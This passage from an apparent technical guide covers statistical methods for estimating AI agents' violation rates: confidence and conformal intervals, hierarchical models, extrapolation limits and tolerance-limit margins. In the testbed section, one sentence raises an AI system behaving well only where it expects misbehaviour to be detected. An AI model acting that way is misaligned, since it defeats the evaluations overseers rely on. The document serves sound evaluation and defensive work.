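Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for general use because both had close to the right coverage at every sample size. The Bayesian interval had an advantage because its prior matched the distribution that generated the true rates. When the rates came from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples. For a safety claim based on zero observed misses, the Clopper–Pearson limit is the better choice. The one-sided Wilson limit would be 8.3% instead of 9.5%, but a probe with a true miss rate of 8.3% would catch 30 violations in a row 7.5% of the time.

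All these limits assume independent runs, but cross-validation makes the errors dependent even when the runs are independent. Grouping can have a larger effect than this. If the 30 violations came from three AI models, ten from each, and the errors had the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the 30 violations would provide about as much information as eight independent runs. The one-sided limit would then be roughly 31%.

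### A hierarchical model for grouped runs

The *clustered standard error* is a standard adjustment for grouped runs that adds a term for how errors in the same group vary together. For the team's six AI models, which made 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6 errors, it is 9.4 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 18 points. But the variation between models is estimated from only six models, and the multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. Treating the six error rates as a sample of six gave a margin of 27 points. In simulations of grouped data by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors also contained the true value too rarely when the dataset was small.

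The only method they tested that had the right coverage at every sample size was a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. Applied to the team's data, it gives each AI model j its own error rate θⱼ and treats the six rates as draws from a common distribution:

θⱼ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here θ is the average error rate across AI models, and d controls how similar the models' error rates are. When d is large, each model's error rate θⱼ is close to θ, but when d is small, some models have almost no errors and others have many. The correlation between errors on two runs of the same AI model is 1/(d + 1), so d = 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and d = 9 to 0.1.

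To fit the model, the team draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors. It weights each pair by the probability of the observed error counts given that pair, resamples the pairs in proportion to those weights, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled values of θ. The code is about 20 lines long and runs in a fraction of a second.

With six groups, the width of the final interval depends largely on the prior for d, because the data provide little information about d. If the average error rate is 20%, the team's error counts are most probable when d is around 2, but they are still a quarter to a third as probable when d is 0.5 or 9. The standard error of the overall rate is about 14 percentage points at d = 0.5 and 7 points at d = 9.

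Bowyer and colleagues use a Gamma(1, 1) prior, which has a mean of 1. Under this prior, the probability that d exceeds 9 is about one in 8,000, and the probability that the correlation is below 0.3 is only 10%. This suits AI models that may differ greatly. For several releases from one developer, a team might prefer a prior of the same shape with a mean of 10, which raises the probability that d exceeds 9 to 41% and leads to a narrower interval. Bowyer and colleagues tested cases where the true distribution of θ differs from the prior, but they kept Gamma(1, 1) for d, so their results do not show how well the method works when AI models are much more alike than that prior assumes. The team should choose two or three plausible priors in advance and report the interval under each. If the release decision changes with the choice of prior, six models are too few to settle it.

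To get an interval for a seventh AI model's error rate, the team draws a new θⱼ for each resampled pair. This interval is much wider than the one for the average. With θ = 20% and d = 2.2, the average has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, while the error rates of individual models have a standard deviation of 22 points.

### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to build intervals around single predictions without assuming that the predictor has the right form or that its errors follow a particular distribution. It uses the errors the predictor made on earlier cases to set the width. The simplest version is *split conformal prediction*. Imagine a team that has measured an agent's violation rate on 39 types of task, chosen at random from a long list, and wants a 95% interval for the rate on another type from the same list:

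1. Split the 39 cases at random into 20 for fitting and 19 for calibration.
2. Fit the predictor on the 20 fitting cases and then leave it unchanged.
3. Predict each of the 19 calibration cases and record the absolute error.
4. Rank the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases. With n = 19, the rank is 19, so the team takes the largest error.
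5. Predict the new case, and add and subtract the chosen error. If that error is 14 percentage points and the prediction is 30%, the interval is 16% to 44%.

The method works because the new case is of the same kind as the other 19, so if all 20 errors were ranked by size, its error would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The chance that it is the largest is one in 20, so the interval contains the measured rate with a probability of at least 95%. The rank is calculated from n + 1 rather than n to count the new case.

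By the same calculation, a finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases. With 18, the required rank is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 errors. The method then returns an infinite interval, which for a rate means 0% to 100%. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases and a 99% interval at least 99.

A poor predictor still gets valid intervals, but they are wide. With 19 calibration cases, a single unusually large error sets the width for every future prediction. Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases for fitting the predictor. An alternative, the *jackknife+*, uses leave-one-out errors so that every case helps to fit the predictor, but it has a weaker worst-case guarantee of 90% coverage for a nominal 95% interval.

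For a predictor that outputs probabilities of "violation" and "harmless", the method produces a set of labels instead of an interval. The error in step 3 becomes one minus the probability the predictor gave to the correct label. If the chosen error is 0.7, the set for a new run includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A run with a 90% probability of a violation gets only the label "violation". A run with a 60% probability of a violation gets both labels, which means the probe cannot determine which is correct and a person should look at the run.

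### What 95% coverage guarantees

The 95% coverage is an average over all new cases. If 90% of an agent's runs are short and always covered, and 10% are long and covered half the time, overall coverage is still 95%. Haußmann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every possible input without further assumptions. Averaging is a serious weakness when violations are rare. If fewer than 5% of runs are violations, the label sets could omit the correct label for every violation and still have 95% coverage. A team can avoid this by calibrating on violations separately, but it then needs at least 19 violations.

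The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets the team might have collected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the actual coverage for a particular set of n cases as Beta(0.95(n + 1), 0.05(n + 1)), provided the cases are independent, no two errors are equal and 0.95(n + 1) is a whole number. For 19 cases this is Beta(19, 1), so coverage falls below x with probability x¹⁹. Setting x¹⁹ to 0.05 gives x = 85.4%, so about one calibration set in 20 produces intervals that cover less than about 85% of new cases.

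| Calibration cases | Rank of the error used | Coverage that one set in 20 falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 85.4% |
| 39 | 38 | 88.4% |
| 99 | 95 | 91.0% |
| 999 | 950 | 93.8% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, far more than most evaluators of agents have. A team with fewer cases can get a stronger guarantee by using the largest of 59 calibration errors to set the width of its intervals. It can then be 95% confident that those intervals cover at least 95% of new cases, because the chance that all 59 errors fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%.

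Checking the coverage on a few new cases is not very informative, because the result varies with both the calibration set and the test cases, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. If a team calibrates on 19 cases and tests on 20, then even when every assumption holds, the intervals have a 12% chance of missing three or more of the 20 and about a 50% chance of covering them all.

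### Intervals for a new AI model

Runs of the same AI model resemble each other, so 60 runs from six models amount to fewer than 60 independent calibration cases for a seventh model. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) introduced a simple solution, which is to choose one run at random from each model and apply split conformal prediction to the six errors. The new model's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the seven errors, so an interval based on the largest of the six has 6/7 coverage, or about 86%, which is the most any finite interval can guarantee.

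Using one run per model discards the other runs and makes the interval depend heavily on which runs the team chooses. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) develops *hierarchical conformal prediction*, which uses all the runs. Each of K calibration groups gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its runs, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error that stands for the new group. The team adds up the weights from the smallest error upward and takes the first error at which the total reaches the coverage it wants. With six groups, the finite errors have a total weight of 6/7, so the highest coverage a finite interval can guarantee is again 86%, however many runs each group has. A finite 95% interval for a new AI model needs at least 19 calibration models.

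Even 86% assumes that the team fitted its predictor on other models. If the team has only six models and uses three for fitting, the remaining three support at most 75%.

With few groups, the intervals also cover more cases than intended at lower confidence levels. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 80% intervals built from ten calibration groups of two cases each covered 85.5% of new cases. Leaving out the weight for the new group made the intervals about a fifth narrower but reduced coverage to 76.6%. With 50 calibration groups of five cases each, coverage was within 1.5 percentage points of 80% with or without the weight.

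Labelling a few runs of the new model can help. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, use about half of these runs to adjust the predictions to the new model and the rest for calibration. Because the new model's set of runs is incomplete, their method assumes it will end up the same size as that of a randomly chosen past model, which is then dropped from calibration. By their formula, with six past models of ten runs each, labelling five runs of a seventh raises the highest possible coverage from 86% to about 90%. A finite 95% interval would need nine labelled runs, almost as many as each earlier model has. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and US income data, so its performance on AI agents is unknown.

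### Exchangeability

All these conformal guarantees depend on *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution, so any of the others could equally well have been the new case. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. For grouped data, Lee and colleagues require the groups to be exchangeable with one another and the runs to be exchangeable within each group.

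A new AI model can easily break this assumption. It may be more capable than the earlier models, be trained differently or have tools they lacked. If the predictor's errors grow with every release, the newest model will always have the largest error, and an interval based on the earlier six will miss every time instead of one time in seven. The developer may also have trained the new model to avoid earlier models' failures, which could change how well the same warning signs predict a violation.

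Mallick and colleagues assume that the number of runs from a past group is unrelated to how that group behaves. A team that runs extra tests on AI models that look suspicious would violate this assumption. Choosing between predictors by their calibration errors introduces selection bias, which also breaks exchangeability.

Conformal prediction intervals do not widen when exchangeability fails, because their width depends only on past errors. Statisticians have extended the method to some known changes, for example by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. The weighting requires knowing how the mix of inputs has changed, and it cannot correct for a new model that behaves differently on the same inputs. Evaluators have to allow for that separately, in the margin for model error.

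A team can look for a trend by listing past errors in order of release. If six models were exchangeable, there would be only a 1 in 720 chance that their errors increased with every release, so that pattern would be a strong reason not to use the interval for the next model. Finding no trend is much weaker evidence that the interval applies, because six errors can look random even when newer models are somewhat harder to predict.

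## Extrapolating when no governing law exists

Held-out tests and conformal intervals both rely on new cases resembling old ones. A team whose runs had at most 20 tool calls has no data resembling the longer runs of a product that allows 500. Engineers can often predict far beyond their measurements, for example from a scale model to a full-size ship, because physical laws connect the two.

### What a law provides

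For small swings, a pendulum of length L takes the time

T = 2π √(L/g)

to swing there and back, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The form of the equation is fixed and g is the only unknown, so one accurate measurement determines g and every further measurement tests the equation. The equation also tells an engineer how to scale up. A 1-metre pendulum takes 2.0 seconds, so a 10-metre one will take 6.3.

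Suppose someone who doesn't know the law for a pendulum's period times pendulums of 0.5 and 1 metre and draws a straight line through the two results. At 0.75 metres, the line is within 1.5% of the true period. At 10 metres, it predicts 12.6 seconds, which is about twice the true value.

Laws also provide checks that need no labels. Conservation of energy means that a pendulum nobody pushes cannot rise above the height of its release. If a simulated pendulum does, the simulation is wrong, even if nobody has timed a real pendulum in those conditions. Finally, the law has a known range of validity. The formula assumes small swings, and the full theory gives the error for larger ones. The true period is 0.8% longer than the formula's for a swing of 20° from vertical and 18% longer for one of 90°.

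*Learning Under Laws* (Singha, 2025) applied such checks to a neural network that simulates a simplified one-dimensional fluid. During training, the method repeatedly moves the network's output to a nearby state that satisfies the physical constraints. Anyone can then test a simulation without knowing the right answer by checking whether total mass has changed, whether the flows into and out of each shock (a sudden jump in the fluid) balance, and whether entropy behaves as thermodynamics requires.

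Singha ran the network for 40 steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. Mass stayed constant to within one part in a billion, but the mean squared error grew nearly 300-fold. Singha calls this "lawful drift", because the simulated fluid obeyed the equations while moving away from the true solution. Training on sequences of up to eight steps cut the final error by almost 80%. The entropy check still found small violations in about a quarter or more of the simulated cells. The method has worked reliably only on one-dimensional systems. Measurements are therefore needed to find wrong predictions that are physically possible, since label-free checks can expose only impossible ones.

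Predictors of AI behaviour have only weak equivalents of these checks, and almost any wrong prediction passes them. A failure rate must lie between 0% and 100%, and an agent must be at least as likely to fail at some point in 200 runs as in the first 100 of them.

### Two curves through the same points

Suppose a team measures how often an agent takes an unauthorised action after different amounts of safety training. Let x be the amount of training on a log scale, where each unit means ten times as much. The rate is 50% at x = 0 and 10% at x = 1, and the team wants to predict it at x = 3.

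A *logistic* curve and a probit curve are both standard choices for rates that fall from 100% towards zero. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, the versions that pass through both measurements are

logistic: p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.197x))

probit: p = Φ(−1.282x)

| x | Logistic | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.52% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.006% |

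At x = 3, the predictions differ by a factor of about 23. In 100,000 runs, the team would expect 137 unauthorised actions under the logistic curve and six under the probit curve. The predictions differ this much because the probit rate falls faster in the tail. Once failures are rare, each extra unit of x divides the logistic rate by about nine, while the probit rate falls by a factor of 19 between x = 1 and x = 2 and 86 between x = 2 and x = 3.

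Cross-validation cannot show which curve is right, because every held-out run comes from the range between 0 and 1, where the curves differ by at most about 1.1 percentage points. Suppose the logistic curve is correct and the team has 60 runs, all at x = 0.5, where the gap is close to its widest. The logistic curve's total log score would be higher by about 0.02 on average, but the difference typically varies by about 0.19 by chance, so the correct curve would score higher only slightly more than half the time.

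With enough runs, the team could find out which of the two curves fits better between 0 and 1, but a third curve could fit equally well there and give different predictions beyond that range. For example, 0.5% of runs might fail however much training the agent gets. Adding that floor to the logistic curve raises the failure rates at x = 0 and x = 1 by less than half a percentage point. At x = 3, the adjusted curve predicts a failure rate of 0.64%, more than 100 times the probit prediction. The higher of the two original predictions is therefore not a safe upper limit.

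A physical law would have determined which curve the team should use. Extreme-value theory plays a similar role in one special case, the largest of many scores drawn from the same distribution. But there is no theorem for how an agent's failure rate depends on its safety training.

### The same problem in METR's data

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has this problem with its best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the system's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

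METR (2026) compared about a dozen ways of fitting this curve and scored them on whole families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system did best, and several quite different methods had similar scores. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the system nearest the limit of the tasks, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. Estimates for other systems generally differed less. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data hardly constrained the curve at that end.

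The choice of curve can also let data at one end of the range change the estimate at the other. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks had made the best-fitting curve steeper. METR (2026) had noted earlier, in a discussion of the measure's limitations, that a logistic curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately.

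With enough data, cross-validation can at least reject a poor curve inside the tested range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Their replacement, a *spline* (a flexible curve made of joined pieces), predicted held-out results better. In the spline, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

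METR had already tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each system. Nguyen and Fithian used a single shape for all 26 systems, so each system's results helped to determine it. But their type of spline is defined to continue as a straight line beyond the longest task, so its better score within the range of tasks is not evidence that the line is accurate.

Forecasts about future AI systems also require extrapolating over time. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis, fits four trends to AI systems' abilities and finds that they describe the past about equally well. A steady exponential trend reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 and one of 125 years in July 2032. An accelerating trend reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029, so the gap between the two forecasts grows from 10 months to 31 as they move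 further from the data. A trend that levels off almost never reaches either horizon.

### The dispute over extrapolation

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, concludes that nobody can extrapolate with confidence from tests of a neural network. Worden argues that engineers trust a device because tests support a simple theory of how it works, and that theory predicts its behaviour in untested cases. By contrast, if a multiplication program looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin, passing 120 tests shows only that those 120 answers are right. Worden considers a neural network similar because a complete theory of one would be a list of billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network.

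The table supports a weaker conclusion than this. If the engineer chooses the 120 entries at random and all are correct, then with 95% confidence at most 2.5% of the table is wrong. This bound follows from random sampling and requires no theory of the table. It is enough for the new-case claim, as long as users pick entries in the same way. It gives no assurance about any particular entry, and little protection against an attacker who looks for wrong entries. Worden's argument is therefore much stronger against the out-of-range claim than against the new-case claim.

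Worden also accepts that a self-driving taxi is safe if it has better expected safety than human drivers and nobody can sabotage it. In Worden's view, the safety case then depends on the whole system, including an outer guardrail that can veto the network's actions. But someone still has to estimate the taxi's expected safety, at least partly from past or simulated journeys.

A simple theory could still describe the combined effect of a network's many weights. A gas contains far more molecules than any network has weights, yet a simple law relates its pressure, volume and temperature. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a comparable theory of neural networks is emerging, partly because simple empirical laws already describe some overall properties, such as how performance improves as networks and their training data grow. However, the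 theory it describes would give accurate averages rather than worst-case limits, and would hold only under certain conditions. It might help predict an average failure rate, but it is unlikely to identify the one prompt that makes an agent delete its user's files.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also doubt that tests alone are enough, but suggest that a rigorous theory of how networks generalise might allow principled extrapolation from a limited set of tests to a broader domain. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but fewer than 0.4% per decade failed once engineers had a deeper theoretical understanding. Better materials and inspection probably contributed too, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from theory. The theory of generalisation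 is also still unfinished, and a team deciding on a release can't wait for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that any test result depends on deployment resembling the test. In their example, an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, and they infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to three per million miles. Even that limit may not hold if human drivers get used to such vehicles and drive more aggressively around them. For stronger guarantees, they favour proving that the AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of its effects on the world.

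A more modest position is that a regularity that has held many times is reliable enough near the conditions in which it held. The history of engineering lends this some support. Simon and colleagues count Hooke's law for springs and Ohm's law for electrical circuits among the simple empirical laws of physics, and note that steam engines came before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamic theory. Engineers still use measured curves for properties such as metal fatigue. Physical models also have model error, as the drift in Singha's simulation shows, so engineering and AI evaluation differ in degree rather than in kind.

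But engineers usually know much more than AI evaluators do about where their curves stop working. They can stretch steel samples until Hooke's law no longer holds, and the next batch of the same steel will behave almost the same way. A new AI model may behave quite differently from the last one, and a regularity can fail in a new domain without warning. METR (2026) found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The persona line of Mukherjee and colleagues likewise worked for most models but had the wrong slope for OLMo.

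Engineers face the same difficulty as evaluators when they have no law for the quantity they need. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) examines the rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters. The 23 earlier launches had taken place at between 53 and 81 °F, and the next was planned for 31 °F. Physics governs how rubber stiffens in the cold, but no equation gave the probability of a damaged seal at a given temperature. Estimating that probability at 31 °F required extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, which is almost 80% of the width of the range with data. A seal failed on that launch, and all seven astronauts died. In the example with two curves, the prediction at x = 3 is even further from the data relative to the tested range, at twice the range's width.

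The modest position is the most useful of these for a team that has to decide now, provided the team measures where the regularity holds and extrapolates only slightly beyond that range. Worden's objection still applies to larger extrapolations.

### Testbeds

Sometimes nobody can measure the behaviour in the conditions that matter. People can't easily check whether an AI system is honest about questions too hard for them to answer, and they can't safely let an agent attempt a real attack. A *testbed* substitutes a similar problem whose results people can check. For example, researchers could use a method for training honest answers on easy questions, then test the model on harder ones that experts can still check, to learn whether the method carries over to questions nobody can check.

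Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, created 69 such changes of domain, in eight categories, for *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. They made the 15 hardest into a benchmark. The reward models were meant to score how well an answer follows instructions, but by default they gave higher scores to answers in the style of characters common in internet text. Techniques that use a reward model's internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still often failed to distinguish following instructions from behaviour that tends to accompany it.

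Failures like these are useful evidence. If a method often fails to extrapolate between two domains that people can check, a developer has little reason to trust it in one they can't. Success would be harder to interpret. The 69 changes are not independent, because they fall into only eight categories. A method that worked in all eight could still fail in 31% of similar categories, by the calculation used earlier for held-out AI models. The target domain may also differ from the tested ones in the respect that makes it impossible to check. For instance, a system might behave well only where it expects people to detect misbehaviour, which they can do in every domain of a testbed.

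Testbeds also evaluate a method rather than a particular AI system, so they can't show that a given probe works on a given release. The usual drop in a probe's accuracy in a new domain, which testbeds can measure, is a reasonable starting point for judging a new probe.

### Working within the validated range

The *validated range* of a predictor is the set of conditions in which someone has measured its held-out error. To map it, the team with 60 runs can list every condition that might affect the result and compare the tests with the product:

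| Condition | In the 60 runs | In the product | What the team has validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | Up to 20 | Up to 500 | Runs of up to 20 calls |
| Tools | Files and email | Files, email and payments | Files and email |
| AI model | Six models | A seventh | New models, if the error on each held-out model was acceptable |

Combinations of conditions also need testing. If the team later tests long runs without payments and short runs with them, it will still have no data on long runs with payments. A large gap in the middle of the range needs its own measurements too, because fitting a curve across it is another kind of extrapolation.

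The team should then hold out the longest runs. It can fit the probe on runs with up to 10 tool calls and test it on those with 11 to 20. It should also run an ordinary cross-validation with training sets of the same size, because a smaller training set alone would make the probe worse. The difference between the two errors estimates how much doubling the length of a run increases the error. Going from 20 calls to 500 takes between four and five doublings, so success on this test is weak support for predictions at 500. If the error rises noticeably after one doubling, the team already has good reason not to extrapolate further.

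New measurements just outside the range are especially valuable. To have an 80% chance of telling the logistic curve from the probit curve, the team would need about 13,000 independent runs at x = 0.5 but only about 1,500 at x = 2. Both figures are for a team that already knows the rates at x = 0 and x = 1 exactly, so the real numbers would be higher.

Before looking at these results, the team should write down several plausible curves, including one that falls slowly and one with a floor. It can then discard any that do clearly worse on held-out data or at the edge, and report the predictions of all the rest. Reporting only the best-scoring curve would hide the disagreement between curves, and its score may be due to chance. The spread of the remaining predictions is a first indication of how much model error to allow for, but the error could be larger because the true curve may not be on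 the list.

The team also needs to state a point beyond which it will not predict. One rule is to stop where the remaining curves disagree by more than the decision can tolerate. If a factor of two is acceptable, the logistic and probit curves allow predictions up to about x = 1.9, and adding the curve with a 0.5% floor lowers the limit to about 1.7. A second rule is to extrapolate no further beyond the data than the predictor has succeeded in an edge test. The team should use the stricter of the two limits.

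A developer who declines to predict can reasonably either pay for tests closer to the conditions of use or restrict the product to the conditions already tested. Restricting the team's agent would mean stopping every run after 20 tool calls and removing the payment tool. Engineers don't need a theory of the agent's neural network to verify that ordinary software enforces both limits.

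## Setting a margin for model error

Even if a product is restricted to conditions the developer has tested, the predicted failure rate for a new AI model will be somewhat wrong. Evaluators can allow for this by adding a *margin* to the prediction before they compare it with a safety limit. A team that predicts one violation in 10,000 runs and can accept one in 1,000 has room for a tenfold error. To judge whether that is enough, the team needs to know how wrong its predictions tend to be.

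### Three sources of error

Suppose the team has predicted the violation rates of several AI models that it left out of the fit. For each model, it calculates the error as log₁₀(measured rate / predicted rate), so an error of 0.3 means the measured rate was about twice the prediction. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, so their variance is 0.09.

Some of this variance is *measurement noise*. A rate based on k violations has a standard error of about 0.43/√k on this scale, so 25 violations per model contribute a variance of 0.0075. Some is *parameter uncertainty*, which arises because the team fitted the predictor to a limited set of AI models. If the predictions vary with a standard deviation of 0.14 when the team refits the predictor to resampled sets of models, parameter uncertainty contributes about 0.02. The remaining 0.0625, a standard deviation of 0.25, is *model error*, which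 comes from using the wrong curve or leaving out a relevant input.

Testing each AI model on ten times as many runs would reduce the total standard deviation only from 0.30 to 0.29. Adding AI models would reduce the parameter uncertainty, but the model error would remain until the team changed the predictor's form or inputs. Haußmann and colleagues make the same distinction and add two sources of uncertainty. Retraining on the same data can produce a different predictor, and averaging several predictors reduces this variation. A change of domain can introduce errors that no amount of data from the old domain would remove.

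With only six AI models, the total variance is too uncertain for the subtraction to be more than a rough guide. The team can use it to decide what to improve, but should base the margin on the total error.

### Kennedy and O'Hagan's decomposition

Engineers had to deal with model error long before AI evaluators did, because their computer simulations never match reality exactly. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed a method that treats the mismatch as an unknown in its own right. In simplified notation, an observation z at input x is

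z(x) = f(x, β) + δ(x) + ε

where f is the simulation's output, β its adjustable parameters, δ the *discrepancy function* and ε the measurement noise. The discrepancy is the difference between reality and the simulation at its best parameter values, and it can vary with x. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented it with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves that usually gives similar values to nearby inputs.

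O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what happens without δ, using an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulation predicts an output of βx, where β is the machine's efficiency at low effort and has a true value of 0.65. Friction makes the real output 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below 0.65x as x grows. Fitting βx to 91 noisy observations with x between 0.1 and 4 gives β = 0.571 with a standard error of 0.012, more than six standard errors from the truth. As more data are added, the estimate approaches 0.565 and the standard error approaches zero, so the analyst becomes more certain of a wrong value.

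Adding δ makes the estimate of β less certain, but the estimate still misses 0.65. For any value of β, the sum f(x, β) + δ(x) matches reality exactly if δ(x) = reality − f(x, β). Even unlimited observations would therefore show only the sum, not how to divide it between f and δ. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) notes that statisticians raised this problem in the published discussion of the 2001 paper. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) adds that the analyst's prior assumptions about δ can affect the estimate of β no matter how much data there is. When there are few observations, assumptions about the size of the noise matter too.

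Suppose an AI evaluator measures violation rates of 1%, 0.32% and 0.25% in three successive releases. If the rate is declining steadily and the rest is noise, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the rates predicts about 0.11% for the fourth release. Alternatively, each release may divide the underlying rate by about three, but a new problem in the third multiplied its rate by 2.5. The fourth release's rate will then be about 0.03% if it doesn't have the problem, or about 0.2% if the problem gets worse by the same factor again. Three points cannot distinguish these explanations, although their predictions differ by up to a factor of six.

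An evaluator usually wants a prediction rather than the true value of β. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) reports that the method is unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the system's response. In O'Hagan's example, predictions at x = 1.5 were good and improved with more data, but more observations did not help at x = 6, which is outside the range of the data. The Gaussian process provides no information about δ that far from the data, so the prediction relies on the simulation alone. The intervals widen there, but O'Hagan warns they may still be too narrow.

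Better predictions beyond the range of the data require prior knowledge about the discrepancy. For the machine, an engineer knows that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow from there, and O'Hagan builds this into the Gaussian process. *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) concludes that only realistic assumptions of this kind recovered the true parameter values. Where observations are too few to assess the discrepancy, the documentation for the mogp-emulator software package suggests asking experts for their judgement. AI evaluators have no comparable knowledge to build in, and experts have little experience of how predictors fail on new AI models. For most teams, the best available evidence is the predictor's past error on groups absent from its training data.

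### From held-out errors to a margin

A *tolerance limit* turns those errors into a margin. It is a value that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of future cases will stay below. To calculate one for a predicted rate, a team can proceed as follows:

1. Decide what will be new in use, such as an AI model, and hold out one such group at a time. Record one error per group, not one per run.
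2. Put the errors on a scale where their size does not depend much on the rate. For small rates, use log₁₀(measured rate / predicted rate). A margin of 2 percentage points might be reasonable for a predicted rate of 30%, but it would overwhelm a prediction of 0.01%. For rates near 50%, the probit scale is better because a multiplied rate could exceed 100%.
3. Choose the share of future groups to cover and the confidence wanted, before looking at the errors.
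4. Calculate the average error ē and the standard deviation s. The one-sided limit is ē + ks, where the multiplier k depends on the number of groups and the choices in step 3.
5. Multiply the prediction by 10 to the power of that limit, and compare the result with the safety limit.

The limit is one-sided because only a rate higher than predicted is dangerous. If a held-out AI model had no violations, the logarithm in step 2 is undefined, so the team needs a rule for such cases. One cautious option is to replace the zero with the upper confidence limit for that model's rate.

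### A worked example with six errors

Suppose the team has six independent errors: −0.35, −0.25, −0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45. Their average is zero and their standard deviation is 0.30. The predictor's worst underestimate was 0.45, so the measured rate was 2.8 times the prediction.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the team treats 0.3 as the exact standard deviation, 95% of future errors will be below 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.49. The margin is then a factor of 10^0.49, or about 3.1. But six errors give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. One team in 20 would, by chance, get an estimate less than half the true value and set its margin far too low.

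The tolerance limit allows for this uncertainty and for the uncertainty in the average. For n groups, a share P and a confidence C, the multiplier is

k = t(C; n − 1, √n z) / √n

where z is the point below which a share P of a standard normal distribution lies (1.645 for 95%), and t is the C quantile of a noncentral t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality √n z. For six groups, 95% coverage and 95% confidence, the table in *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives k = 3.707. The limit is 3.707 × 0.3 = 1.11, so the margin is a factor of about 13.

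For the team that predicted one violation in 10,000 runs, the choice of method determines whether the result falls below the limit of 0.1%. With the same data and prediction, a factor of 3.1 gives about 0.03%, well below the limit, while a factor of 13 gives 0.13%, which is above it.

The next table shows how the margin depends on the number of groups when the standard deviation is 0.3 and both percentages are 95%. The formula above gives the multipliers for ten or more groups.

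| Independent held-out groups | Multiplier k | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.66 | 198 times |
| 4 | 5.15 | 35 times |
| 5 | 4.20 | 18 times |
| 6 | 3.71 | 13 times |
| 10 | 2.91 | 7.5 times |
| 20 | 2.40 | 5.2 times |
| 60 | 2.02 | 4.0 times |

Increasing the number of groups from three to six reduces the margin far more than increasing it from 20 to 60. A developer with three past releases can therefore reduce its margin a lot by measuring a few more AI models, including other companies' models if they are similar enough.

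The margin depends on the chosen coverage and confidence levels as much as on the number of groups. With the same six errors, covering 90% of future groups with 90% confidence requires a factor of 5.6, while covering 99% with 95% confidence requires a factor of 33. A team that chose these levels after seeing the resulting factors could pick the ones that gave the margin it wanted.

A developer who cares only about the next release might use a *prediction limit* instead. With six errors, the limit gives a factor of 4.5. Its 95% coverage is an average over the sets of errors the team might have collected, as it is for a conformal interval. A regulator who will apply one margin to many releases has more reason to ask for the tolerance limit, because an unlucky set of six errors would make the margin too small for all of them.

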